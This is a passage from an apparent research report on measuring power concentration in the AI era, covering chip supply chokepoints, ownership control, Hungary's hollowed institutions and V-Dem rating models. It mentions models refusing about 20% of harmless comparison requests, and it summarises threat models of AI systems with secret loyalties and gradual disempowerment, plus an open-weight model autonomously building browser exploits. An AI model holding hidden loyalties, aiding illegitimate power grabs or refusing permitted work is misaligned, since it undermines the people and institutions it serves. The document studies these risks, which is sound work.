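A chokepoint is an input that has few or no substitutes and comes from one or a few suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates the HHI for each of several layers of the AI supply chain and finds that it rises steeply towards the physical inputs. The use of leading models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below the US threshold for high concentration. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, scores 4,174 because three firms make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit, scores 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced circuits score 10,000 because a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them all. Production of gallium, a metal used in electronics, scores about 9,800 when shares are measured by country.

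Besides market share, it matters how easily a buyer can switch suppliers. A cloud company that falls out with Nvidia can buy chips from AMD or design its own, at some expense. A chip maker that loses access to ASML's best machines has no other supplier for them. Prices are a poor guide to this dependence. Doubling the price of an input that makes up 1% of a chip's cost raises that cost by only 1%, but the chip can't be made without the input. According to the paper, the threat is the loss of supply, so an indicator should estimate how much production would stop if a supplier withdrew and how long it would take to replace that supplier.

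Network data can help find chokepoints, but can also miss them. Cen and colleagues use an algorithm to sort organisations into communities that deal mostly with each other, then count each organisation's partners in other communities. In compute and hardware, Nvidia has 165 such partners and AMD, in second place, has 48. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, has only 27, and ASML is not among the top ten. A supplier with few direct customers gets a low count even if the whole industry depends on those customers. A separate calculation of who supplies whom puts TSMC at the top, so an index builder would need to look at the direction of ties as well as their number.

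Chokepoints can also change. For every mineral with reported reserves, *Artificial Intelligence* finds that deposits are less concentrated than refining. Countries could therefore build refineries elsewhere, and a score would have to track any they build.

### Control through chains of ownership

Market shares do not show who owns the companies. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* reviews methods for tracing ownership from one company to the next. One method, ultimate control, moves up the chain through every shareholder with more than a fixed portion of the votes, such as 20%, until it reaches an owner whom nobody else controls. If a founder owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of an AI developer, the founder is entitled to only 36% of the developer's profits (0.6 × 0.6) but can win every majority vote at both companies.

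The network control value adds up everything an owner controls, directly or through other companies:

NCVᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ CᵢⱼNCVⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value of company j, and Cᵢⱼ is the share of control that owner i has over it. The first sum covers the companies that i controls directly, and the second adds what those companies control. If a majority of votes counts as full control, both links in the founder's chain have C = 1. Suppose the developer is worth $100 billion and the holding company has no other assets. The founder's control value is then $100 billion, although the founder's financial stake is worth $36 billion. A study that applied this measure to transnational corporations found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, controlled companies with nearly 80% of the revenue. When companies own parts of each other, the formula can count the same control several times, and a later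 version subtracts the excess.

These methods matter for AI because its companies often own all or part of one another. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to data from Cen and colleagues. A list that still showed three independent companies would understate concentration. Smaller stakes are harder to count. In 2025, ASML acquired about 11% of Mistral, a French model developer, and a seat on its strategic committee. With a 20% threshold, the ultimate-control method would record ASML as having no influence over Mistral.

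The Shapley-Shubik index handles minority stakes better. It counts how often each shareholder turns a losing coalition into a winning one, across every order in which shareholders could join. If three shareholders have 50%, 49% and 1%, and a decision needs more than half the votes, the largest is decisive in four of the six possible orders and the others in one each. The 1% holder therefore has as much voting power as the 49% holder. Some newer methods combine this calculation with chains of ownership, and can also identify intermediaries such as large asset managers. All these methods measure voting power, but much influence in AI comes from contracts. Public documents link Microsoft and OpenAI through investment in all 48 months that Cen and colleagues cover, and through supply in 39 of them.

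### From resources to power

All these counts describe bases of power in Dahl's sense. Shapiro warned that a large market share does not even prove market power. A company may have a large share because it makes the best product, and may lose that share when a competitor makes a better one. Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. One study cited in *Artificial Intelligence* found that US product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014, while local markets became less concentrated.

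Nvidia's four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch takes these to be the biggest cloud and internet companies, a group that includes Google and Amazon, which also design their own chips. Because Nvidia depends on so few buyers, some of them potential competitors, it has less freedom to dictate terms than its 83% share suggests. Parties to a rental contract can also depend on each other. SpaceX now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, its rivals in AI. Whether this gives SpaceX power over them depends on how quickly it could cut them off and whether they could find chips elsewhere, and neither ownership nor usage data include that information.

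Government power is the largest gap in the counts, because governments can command chips they do not own. In Cen and colleagues' ranking of who supplies whom, the United States and its armed forces are near the bottom because they mostly buy. Yet the US government decides which chips Nvidia may export. Epoch AI reports that after the government tightened the rules for one chip model, official Nvidia exports to China paused and Huawei became the main source of AI computing power there. An emergency law could even let a president direct every data centre in the country. The president would then control most of the world's AI computing power, while the ownership data would still put Google's share at 25%. An index therefore needs an indicator of what governments can lawfully order companies to do, and of whether courts would stop them from ordering more.

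Open-weight models complicate the count because they can spread AI capabilities beyond the companies that own the most chips. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without asking permission. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, without human help and for about $1,000 each. Not long ago, this took a skilled team or special access to a closed model. The ability has spread even though most of the world's AI chips are still in one country and five companies own most of them.

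A count of chips would miss this change and a count of people who can download a model would exaggerate it, so it makes sense to record both. The download count exaggerates because someone with a million chips can run a thousand times as many copies as someone with a thousand chips, and many of the feared uses of AI, such as replacing a civil service, require enormous numbers of copies. For models, an index builder could count the independent organisations whose systems come within a chosen distance of the best. That distance could be measured with Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Bogaart and colleagues give 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, outsiders can only test what a company lets them use, so if a developer kept its strongest system for itself, the count would miss the extra lead.

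## Detect institutions that survive only in form

Counts are useful for measuring chips and models, but they are of little use for courts, parliaments and elections, because nearly every country has all three, including most dictatorships. A hollowed-out institution keeps its legal form and can look the same from the outside, but it no longer constrains those in power. An index that gave credit for having a court would rate a hollowed-out court and a working one equally.

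### Scheppele's "Frankenstate"

Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, is a well-documented example. *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism* (Kim Lane Scheppele, 2013) uses it to describe rulers who stay in power without brute force. They keep the formal features of democracy but change technical rules, such as how parliament picks judges. Scheppele called the result a "Frankenstate" because its rules come from normal democracies, just as the parts of Frankenstein's monster came from other living things.

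Scheppele argues that the harm comes from combining rules that are each reasonable alone. A checklist won't reveal this, because a reviewer can truthfully tick the boxes for elections and parliamentary government. Some healthy democracies have only two main parties, and some have no independent ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the state. But if a country has one dominant party, a single-chamber parliament and no independent watchdogs, the government may meet no resistance.

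Moderate weaknesses in an institution can compound. Suppose a constitutional court may review 60% of a government's unlawful measures. Independent judges hear 60% of those cases and always rule correctly, while loyalists hear the rest and always side with the government. Parliament lets 60% of the court's rulings against the government stand and overrides the rest. The court stops only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of unlawful measures. A reviewer who scored the three features separately would give each 0.6 and might conclude that the court still stopped most abuses.

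### How Hungary's checks stopped working

In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won 53% of the party-list vote and 68% of the seats. This gave it the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution in the single-chamber parliament, where the main check on such a majority was the Constitutional Court. Parliament changed the selection rules so that Fidesz could choose the court's judges without other parties' votes, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and cut its jurisdiction in some areas. A new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012. Within three years of the election, Hungary had passed more than 400 new laws, and many of the important rules had a respectable justification or a foreign model.

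| Rule | Justification | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower retirement age for judges | Older judges had outdated training | Many court leaders lost their posts |
| Officials can move a case to another court | Shorter backlogs | Party appointees could choose who heard political cases |
| Two-thirds votes and long terms for heads of watchdogs | Independence from the government of the day | Fidesz filled every post alone, often for longer than one parliament |
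| A council can veto budgets that add to debt | Sound public finances | Loyalists could bring down a later government |
| Election rules from Germany and Britain | Other democracies use them | Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45% of the vote |

The last row comes from *Hungary and the End of Politics*, Scheppele's account of the 2014 election in The Nation. When critics objected to a rule, government spokespeople named another country that had it. They were often right, but no other country had all of these rules.

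Some obvious tests of how institutions work in practice would have been misleading in Hungary too. The Constitutional Court at first ruled against the government several times, so anyone counting the government's defeats would have seen a strong court. Parliament then amended the constitution to cancel the rulings, or took more powers away from the court. In 2012, the Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice ruled against the sudden change in judges' retirement age. The government took the judges back, but not in their old leadership posts. An expert asked whether the government obeyed court rulings could reasonably have said yes.

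Existing indices recorded some of this early. Writing in the same newsletter as Scheppele, the political scientist Grigore Pop-Eleches pointed out that Freedom House still classed Hungary as Free, although its separate rating of press freedom had fallen by 13 points out of 100 in two years. Freedom House did not move the country to Partly Free until its 2019 edition, years after its detailed scores had shown the decline.

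### What the election of 2026 revealed

On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz, although Scheppele had described the odds of challenging a Frankenstate as hopeless in 2013. *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (Végh, 2026) stresses that Fidesz lost within the electoral system it had designed to keep itself in power. Hungary's elections were unfair, but they could still remove a government, so it would have been wrong to give them a check score of 0.

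*How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele 2026) explains how the electoral rules Orbán wrote ended up helping his opponent. Some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters and some city districts had up to 90,000, so a rural vote could count three times as much as a city vote. This helped Orbán as long as he won the countryside, but Magyar spent most of two years campaigning there, sometimes in six or eight villages a day, and gained the advantage instead. The vote and seat shares below come from *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski 2026) for 2022 and 2026, and from Scheppele for earlier years.

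| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats | Seats divided by votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% | 1.28 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% | 1.49 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% | 1.26 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 70% | 1.30 |

The winner's bonus was about as large in 2010, before Fidesz rewrote the rules, as it was in 2022, so its size doesn't show whether someone has rigged the system. The lead that each side needs to win a majority would be a better indicator. Scheppele estimated that in 2014 the opposition needed at least 6% more votes than Fidesz to win a bare majority. Under neutral rules, both sides would need about the same lead.

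Orbán's defeat also exposed a weakness in measures that count how often an institution objects. Scheppele (2026) writes in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* that the Fidesz loyalists in supposedly independent offices had approved whatever their party wanted. When Magyar told them to resign, President Tamás Sulyok replied that the new system needed checks and balances. Scheppele expected him and the Constitutional Court to block the most important reforms. If they had, a count of vetoes would have shown constraints on government recovering, although the same people would have been serving the same party. Comparing how an institution treats governments of different parties is more informative, but this is only possible where power has changed hands.

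Parliament acted first, amending the constitution in mid-July to end Sulyok's term early. The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he felt he had no choice but to approve the change. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, lists the amendment's other provisions. An age limit of 70 removed four of the 15 constitutional judges, including the court's president. The remaining judges can again choose the court's president and fully review budget and tax laws. The budget council has lost its veto.

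Both Fidesz and Tisza used an age limit to remove judges, and the two rules look similar on paper. According to OSW, supporters of the reforms argue that parliament had to act quickly because the defeated party could otherwise have kept its influence over the state. Critics fear that every future majority will do the same. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, asks whether Magyar can repair the rule of law without breaking it. On the right, McCarthy (2026), in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, denies that Magyar has a mandate to weaken the country's constitutional barriers. The text of the amendment can't settle this. We would have better evidence if the new court ruled against Magyar on something he cared about and he obeyed.

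### Remedies from democracy research

The most common way to detect institutions that survive only in form is to ask about practice as well as law. V-Dem asks its experts how often the government complies with important high court decisions it disagrees with. It also asks how likely the legislature would be to investigate the executive and reach unfavourable findings if the executive had broken the law. Freedom House considers both law and practice but gives more weight to practice.

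Scoring an institution's legal powers separately from its practice lets researchers measure the gap between them. A court that scores 0.9 for legal powers and 0.3 for practice has probably lost power that it still holds on paper, while one that scores 0.3 for both was weak by design. Practice can also score higher than legal powers. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so they would score low for legal powers, yet British governments normally obey them.

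Another remedy is to give less weight to whatever a government can easily fake. V-Dem's electoral index does this for the right to vote and for whether officials are elected, because authoritarian governments can grant both without risking their power. But a real loss of either then lowers the score less too. If the right to vote made up 10% of an additive index, taking it away from half of all adults would lower the score by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

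Neither remedy fully answers Scheppele's argument, because both still score the parts of a system one at a time. An index could also follow a sample of disputes about measures that the leader wanted and somebody challenged, tracking each from beginning to end. Researchers would record whether the case reached independent judges, who won, whether the government complied, and whether the ruling still had any effect a year later. In Hungary, this would have detected both the cancelled rulings and the judges who came back without their old posts.

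The sample would miss disputes that never arise. Péter Polt was Hungary's prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025, and Scheppele writes that he never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle, however visible the corruption. Researchers would have found no such cases to follow. A shortage of cases can also be a good sign, since a government that expects to lose in court may not try anything unlawful. To tell whether a shortage reflects restraint by the government or a failure to prosecute, researchers would need evidence of wrongdoing that should have led to a case, such as from journalists' investigations or audits.

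### Losing a check without changing the law

AI could hollow out an institution without any new legislation, whereas in Hungary an observer could date most of the changes by the laws that made them. Suppose the law requires an official's signature before an agency can stop someone's benefits or detain a suspect. If the official approves whatever an AI system proposes, the signature no longer protects anyone. An army could likewise keep its ranks and chain of command after machines had replaced most of the people who could refuse an order.

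Some limits on power have never been written in law. Alan Rozenshtein argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that American presidents have had more legal authority over the executive branch than they could use, because nobody can personally supervise millions of employees. AI systems that read every file and relay every instruction could remove this limit. An index of legal powers would show no change, because the president's formal authority would be the same. A practical indicator could be the share of agency decisions that the president's office can monitor or change directly.

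In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name three dangers that would be hard to see from an organisation chart: AI systems loyal to an institution's head, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Inspectors could check whether a government AI system follows the law or its superior when the two conflict, whether independent experts have tested it for hidden loyalties, and how many organisations can use systems of similar strength.

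*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, much as the law expects human officials to do. If governments adopted this, AI agents could refuse some of the illegal orders that people refuse now. A rule that all government systems must obey the law would still be only a formal safeguard. To assess the safeguard in practice, an index could measure the share of unlawful test instructions that the systems refuse and the number of people who could switch the refusals off.

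*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions could drift away from what people want, even if every official means well, once AI replaces the work and cooperation that institutions now need from people. A fall in the share of national income that goes to workers, or in the share of taxes they pay, could therefore be an early sign. An index should look for unintended losses of influence as well as deliberate seizures of power. For example, a parliament may lose influence because its members rely on AI for every briefing.

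### Pairing each rule with evidence of practice

An index could pair a formal indicator with a practical one for each of the five illustrative checks. The table lists candidate indicators, which nobody has tested yet. The check on armed forces and police has two rows because reviewing a recommendation and refusing an order are different tasks.

| Check | On paper | In practice | Who holds the data |
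|---|---|---|---|
| Police | An officer must review every machine recommendation | Share of recommendations that officers overturn | Police forces and their software suppliers |
| Armed forces | Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders | Smallest number of people whose refusal would stop an operation | Defence ministries, mostly in secret |
| Courts and legislature | People can challenge automated decisions in court | Share of challenged decisions that judges reverse and agencies then correct | Courts, and agencies for the corrections |
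| Independent information | The law protects a free press | Number of separate owners behind the main news outlets and AI assistants | Company registers and audience surveys |
| Access to AI and chips | Outsiders may apply to use a developer's best systems | Share of applicants accepted, and how long they wait | Developers and applicants |
| Dependence on citizens | Parliament must approve taxes | Share of revenue from taxes on people's work and spending | Finance ministries |

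The overturn rate is the easiest of these to misread. A low rate may mean that officers approve everything, or that the recommendations are good. If officers never overturn a correct recommendation, the rate is

overturn rate = e × c

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and c is the share of wrong ones that officers catch. Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong in one police force and its officers catch 90% of them. In another force, 20% are wrong and officers catch 9%. Both overturn 1.8% of recommendations. Out of 10,000 recommendations, however, 20 wrong ones get through in the first force and 1,820 in the second.

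Inspectors could measure c directly by planting recommendations they know to be wrong and stopping them before anyone acts on them. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray pictures. Officers in the first force would catch about 90 of 100 planted errors and those in the second about 9, which could serve as check scores of 0.9 and 0.09. The planted cases should include some that are factually correct but unlawful, such as a recommendation to watch a journalist over an article, because an officer who is good at spotting mistaken identities may still approve unlawful surveillance. The test fails if officers learn to recognise planted cases.

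Workload is a useful supplement to the overturn rate because it is harder to explain away. An officer who has to review 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. That is too little time for a serious review of a complicated case, however many recommendations the officer overturns. Workload can show only that a check is failing, not that it works, because an officer with more time may still not look closely.

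For armed forces, the number of people who could refuse depends on the operation. Air defence may legitimately need few people because missiles arrive within minutes. An operation inside the country, such as closing a parliament building, would be more relevant. An independent inspector with security clearance could examine who would have to take part and publish only the total. Even a high number can mislead if the leader has picked everyone for loyalty. Hungary's anti-terrorism police, the TEK, formally reported to the cabinet, but Scheppele writes that everyone knew the force worked for Orbán, whose former bodyguard led it. An index would therefore also need to record who appoints and dismisses the people it counts.

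Court reversals depend on which cases reach a judge. People may stop appealing because decisions have improved, because appeals are expensive, or because they expect to lose. If only 1% of those affected appeal, even a high reversal rate protects few of them. Auditors could randomly sample decisions that nobody appealed and estimate how many were wrong. They would also need to know who assigns cases to judges, since in Hungary that power made it possible to send political cases to friendly courts.

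The remaining pairs can also mislead. A developer may reject applicants because a system could help criminals, which reduces access but isn't an attempt to gain power. News outlets with different owners may all depend on government advertising, and several AI assistants may run on the same model. Taxes on work can fall as a share of revenue because oil prices have risen. In each case the practical indicator shows where to look, and someone who knows the country has to find out why it changed.

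### Two instruments that measure promises and practice

The AI Pluralism Index rates organisations that build AI on how far the people affected can shape their decisions. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* gives participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability equal weight in the index. Coders award credit only for evidence that anyone can inspect, such as policies, audit reports and minutes. They give none for a statement of principles without a mechanism for putting them into practice. A public consultation earns credit if the organisation also published what it did with the responses.

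Much of the evidence is missing. The index can ignore the unknown items, count them as 0 to get a lower bound, or count them as 1 to get an upper bound. In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 on the known items, which were about 40% of the total, and Anthropic scored 0.20 on the known items, which were about 28%. If the gaps were spread evenly over the four areas, OpenAI's lower bound would be 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.13 and its upper bound 0.13 + 0.60 = 0.73. Anthropic's would be 0.06 and 0.78. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the pilot doesn't establish which company gives people more influence.

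The index scores documented practice, which is better evidence than promises but may not match what companies do. Mushkani acknowledges that organisations could game it by publishing documents without changing their behaviour. For example, a company could give an advisory board a charter, regular meetings and published minutes, then record all of its advice and reject it. This would still produce most of the evidence that coders look for. Adding the share of recommendations that changed a decision would help, although a company could then arrange for its board to recommend only what the company already planned. A company that listens to outsiders in private gets no credit.

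PowerBench, which Martorell and colleagues released in October 2026, tests models' behaviour directly. Language models wrote 576 requests to the researchers' specifications for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, and 192 comparison requests that shift no power but might be declined by a cautious model. The researchers sent each request to the models under test, and another model judged whether the answer gave any significant help. Its verdicts matched those of the majority of human judges on 88% of a sample of 60 answers. The tested models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. They refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

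These refusals show how models behave in practice, which a developer's policy does not. Martorell and colleagues note that developers have published commitments on this subject, including one that their models should not help concentrate power illegitimately. But the benchmark can't show whether a company has kept that commitment, because none of the benchmark's requests involve illegal or harmful means. Many ambitions that take power from someone else are legitimate, such as winning a colleague's job, and a model that helps with them may be following its developer's policy. Refusals also partly reflect general caution. Models refused 20.3% of the comparison requests, and those that refused more of these tended to refuse more power-shifting requests too.

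Average refusal rates are also a poor measure of how well models would restrain a determined user. The rates for individual models ranged from about 1% to 35%, and someone who can choose freely among them can use the most permissive. The benchmark sent each request only once, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary test of eight models, switching it on lowered refusals on average. A government could also retrain its systems or give them different instructions from the generic ones in the benchmark. To find out whether a ministry's AI systems would refuse an unlawful order, inspectors would have to test the versions the ministry uses and repeat the test after every change.

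## Collect expert ratings and model their disagreement

Many practical indicators, such as the number of appeals against automated decisions, need someone to interpret them. Democracy indices leave such judgements to experts, who often disagree. Little and Meng (2024) report in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that the standard deviation of V-Dem raters' answers to the same question is usually 20 to 25% of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, a typical rater is therefore almost a point from the average. If five raters had a standard deviation of 1 point and made independent errors, the standard error of their average would be 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. A country could change quite a lot before the change showed clearly in such an average.

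### Why raters disagree

Suppose two experts rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, whether a country's soldiers could stop an unlawful operation by refusing to take part. One answers 1 and the other 3. They may know different facts, perhaps because only one has heard that the army bought driverless combat vehicles. They may know the same facts but use the scale differently, so that what one calls "partly" the other calls "fully". Or they may understand the question differently. One may count only soldiers with a legal right to refuse, and the other anyone whose absence would halt the operation.

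A statistical model can reduce the errors caused by gaps in raters' knowledge, as long as those errors are random. Random errors tend to cancel out as the number of raters grows, and the model can give less weight to erratic raters and correct for differences in strictness. But it can't supply a fact that none of the raters knows. If they all rely on the same misleading news report, adding more raters only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017) point out in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* that experts who make similar errors will agree reliably without being right.

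Statistical methods can't correct for raters understanding a question differently, because the raters are measuring different things. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* when they asked AI experts who was responsible for addressing risks to the welfare of AI systems. Some experts thought the question was about harm to the AI systems and others thought it was about harm to people, so an average of their answers would describe neither group's view. The researchers noticed this from the experts' written comments and left these ratings out of their main charts. An index builder should ask raters for their reasons, at least in a pilot, and rewrite any question that raters understand in different ways.

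### How V-Dem models a rating

V-Dem uses item response theory, a family of models from psychological and educational testing. In a school test, whether a pupil answers correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. In V-Dem's version, an expert's rating depends on the situation in the country and the expert's own standards.

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, assume that each question has a true latent value z for each country and period. A rater perceives z with some random error, so the perceived value is z + e. The rater then compares this perception with personal cut-points. On a scale from 0 to 3 there are three of them, marking the borders between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, and between 2 and 3. The probability that a rater chooses category k is

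P(y = k) = F(γₖ − βz) − F(γₖ₋₁ − βz)

Here y is the rater's answer. Categories are numbered from 1, so answers 0 to 3 correspond to categories 1 to 4. F is the cumulative normal distribution, so F(x) is the probability that a standard normal error is no larger than x. For example, F(1) is about 0.84. β is the rater's reliability, or 1 divided by the typical size of the rater's errors. γₖ is the rater's upper cut-point for category k, multiplied by β. The lowest category has no lower cut-point and the highest has no upper one, so γ₀ is minus infinity and γ₄ is plus infinity.

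The formula gives the probability that the perceived value falls between two neighbouring cut-points. This is the probability that it falls below the upper cut-point minus the probability that it falls below the lower one.

Suppose a country has a latent value of 0.4. A strict rater has cut-points at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a lenient rater has them at −1.5, −0.5 and 0.3. If both perceive the value without error, the strict rater answers 1, because 0.4 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the lenient rater answers 3, because 0.4 is above their highest cut-point. Their ratings differ by two points on a scale from 0 to 3, even though they perceive the same value.

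Random errors make other answers possible. If β is 1, the probability that the strict rater answers 1 is F(0.5 − 0.4) − F(−0.5 − 0.4), which is 0.54 − 0.18, or 36%. The table gives the probability of each answer, rounded to the nearest whole percentage.

| Rater | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, β = 1 | 18% | 36% | 32% | 14% |
| Strict, β = 2 | 4% | 54% | 41% | 1% |
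| Lenient, β = 1 | 3% | 16% | 28% | 54% |
| Lenient, β = 2 | 0% | 4% | 38% | 58% |

Doubling β halves the typical error and makes answers far from the expected one rare. The strict rater still often answers 2, because the country is only 0.1 below the cut-point for that answer. If β is close to 0, a rater's answers hardly depend on the country and are little more than noise.

V-Dem has only the experts' answers to work from, so it uses a computer to search for the combinations of latent values, cut-points and reliabilities that would make those answers likely. The model infers a rater's reliability mostly from how closely their scores rise and fall with those of others who rated the same cases, and it gives more weight to reliable raters. Marquardt and Pemstein mention an expert on Russia who rated the Stalin years as the freest from political killings, and the model gave that expert's answers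 much less influence.

Few people would object in that case, but the same rule can penalise a dissenter who is right. If four raters trust a defence ministry's public statements and the fifth has seen its secret plans, the fifth will look unreliable. Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge that the method assumes the average expert is unbiased once the model has corrected for strictness.

### What a shared vignette reveals

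The answers 1 and 3 alone do not show whether the two raters differed in strictness or knew different facts. An anchoring vignette helps separate these explanations. It is a short invented case that contains everything needed to answer the question, so no rater has an advantage from knowing the country. Suppose both raters read three vignettes, with latent values of −1, 0 and 1, and perceive them correctly.

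| Case | Latent value | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette A | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vignette B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Vignette C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Real country | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |

The lenient rater is one point higher on every vignette, so much of the gap on the real country probably comes from the raters' difference in strictness. Once the model has estimated each rater's cut-points, the two answers no longer conflict. A 1 from the strict rater means the value is between −0.5 and 0.5, and a 3 from the lenient rater means it is above 0.3. If neither rater made an error, the value is between 0.3 and 0.5, which is a narrower range than either rating gives alone.

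A plain average discards this information. It gives the country a 2, and replacing the lenient rater with another strict one would lower the score to 1, even if the country hadn't changed. Averages can also rank countries in the wrong order. If the country at 0.4 had only strict raters and a worse country at 0 had only lenient ones, the better country would score 1 and the worse one 2.

V-Dem has used vignettes in every survey round since 2016, and the response rate among returning experts has often approached 80%. Its team tries to write cases close to the border between two answers, because these reveal the most about where a rater places that border. Nearly everyone would give the same answer to an extreme case. The team also checks whether experts rank the vignettes in the same order and replaces those that perform badly. Strictness alone would move all of a rater's answers in the same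 direction, so raters who disagree about which of two invented countries is better may be reading the question differently.

### Comparing countries and years

Most V-Dem experts rate only one country. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025*, 61% of them were born or live in the main country they rate. This brings in local knowledge but makes countries harder to compare. If experts on Norway are all strict and experts on Brazil are all lenient, researchers can't detect the difference from their separate answers.

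Bridge coders are experts who rate a second country over a long period. An expert who has rated both Norway and Brazil applies one set of standards to both, which helps show how the standards of the other experts on Norway compare with those of the other experts on Brazil. V-Dem finds bridge coding most useful when the two countries have very different histories, because the expert then uses more of the scale. Lateral coders rate several extra countries for a single year, usually 2012. V-Dem once fed these ratings directly into the countries' scores, but some scores then jumped in the year the lateral coders had rated. It now uses lateral ratings only to learn about the raters' standards.

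The model also assumes that experts on the same country have similar cut-points, and that average cut-points don't differ greatly between countries. One bridge coder can therefore provide information about other experts on the same country who rated only that one. This is a reasonable way to use scarce data, though Pemstein and colleagues admit they can't rule out remaining problems in comparing countries.

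An expert's ratings for successive years may not be separate judgements, because V-Dem's web form lets experts drag one answer across many years. If five experts all give a peaceful country the top answer for every year from 1950 to 1999, they produce 250 matching ratings but probably make only five judgements. Counting all 250 as independent would make the experts seem extraordinarily reliable and the range of uncertainty much too narrow. V-Dem therefore merges any stretch of years in which no expert changed an answer into one observation. Pemstein and colleagues think this may be too cautious, but they would rather overstate the uncertainty than understate it.

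Their example of political killings in the Netherlands shows what the model adds and where it can go wrong. The scale runs from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). With raw averages, the 95% confidence intervals for all periods from 1900 to 2014 overlap substantially, even those for the Nazi occupation and recent decades. The model clearly separates the occupation from the other periods.

One version of the model, however, pulled down the estimates for peaceful years because it began with the usual assumption that any country is probably near the middle of the scale. The estimate dropped in 2013 and 2014, the only period in which every rater agreed that there were no political killings. V-Dem now starts from the average of the raw ratings, weighted by the raters' stated confidence, and departs from that average where the data justify it. With this change, 2013 and 2014 have the highest estimate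 of any period. But where there are few bridges between countries, the result stays close to the average that the model was supposed to improve on.

### When the model beats a plain average

Nobody knows the true value of a latent variable, so real ratings can't show which method estimates it most accurately. Marquardt and Pemstein therefore simulated expert ratings. They treated V-Dem's average ratings of political killings as the true values, kept the real pattern of who had rated which country, and generated the answers that imperfect experts would have given. They then compared the average with six models across 21 combinations of three levels of variation in expert reliability and seven patterns of scale use.

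When the simulated experts were equally reliable or differed only moderately, the average usually recovered the true values about as well as the models did. When reliability varied a great deal, the models that estimated each expert's reliability did much better than the average. In this condition, about 18% of the experts tended to give higher scores when things got worse.

A model with separate cut-points for every rater was generally the safe choice, though no model was best in every case. A simpler model, which shifts all of a rater's cut-points by the same amount, did better when raters differed greatly in overall strictness. It tended to do worse than the others when the differences between raters had no such pattern.

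*Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021) tested further assumptions about how experts turn perceptions into answers. The average again performed about as well as the better models when experts made small errors, and worse when the errors were large. The median did poorly under most assumptions, so it is a poor shortcut for limiting the influence of extreme raters. Models that treated every expert as unrelated to the others also did poorly, because each expert gave so few answers that a model also has to use information from similar raters.

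These results support using the model, mainly because nobody knows in advance how reliable a panel will be. They also suggest that a small project with carefully chosen raters could start with averages without much harm. On the real V-Dem data, the models' estimates correlated highly with the averages, and the most visible gain was precision. For Turkey and Russia, the confidence intervals around the averages covered almost the whole scale in many years.

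The simulations can't show what happens when most experts share a bias, or when they have different concepts in mind. The model also assumes that a rater's standards stay the same over time, which Little and Meng doubt.

### Why AI is harder to rate

Many of V-Dem's experts rate more than a century of history, so the model has a lot of data on them. A panel on AI-driven power would provide much less. On a scale from 0 to 3, the model has to estimate four quantities for each rater (three cut-points and a reliability), but a rater who assesses one country for one year supplies only one rating. Adding years may not help much, because V-Dem's merging rule would turn five years without change into one observation.

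Vignettes could fill part of this gap. If every rater assessed the same six, the model would have six shared cases on which to compare them. Raters could also score a few earlier years, such as 2000, 2010 and 2020, before automated forces or AI assistants were common. V-Dem similarly asks new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well as recent years. Otherwise, newcomers may judge a country only against the past few decades and use different standards from colleagues who rated the whole century.

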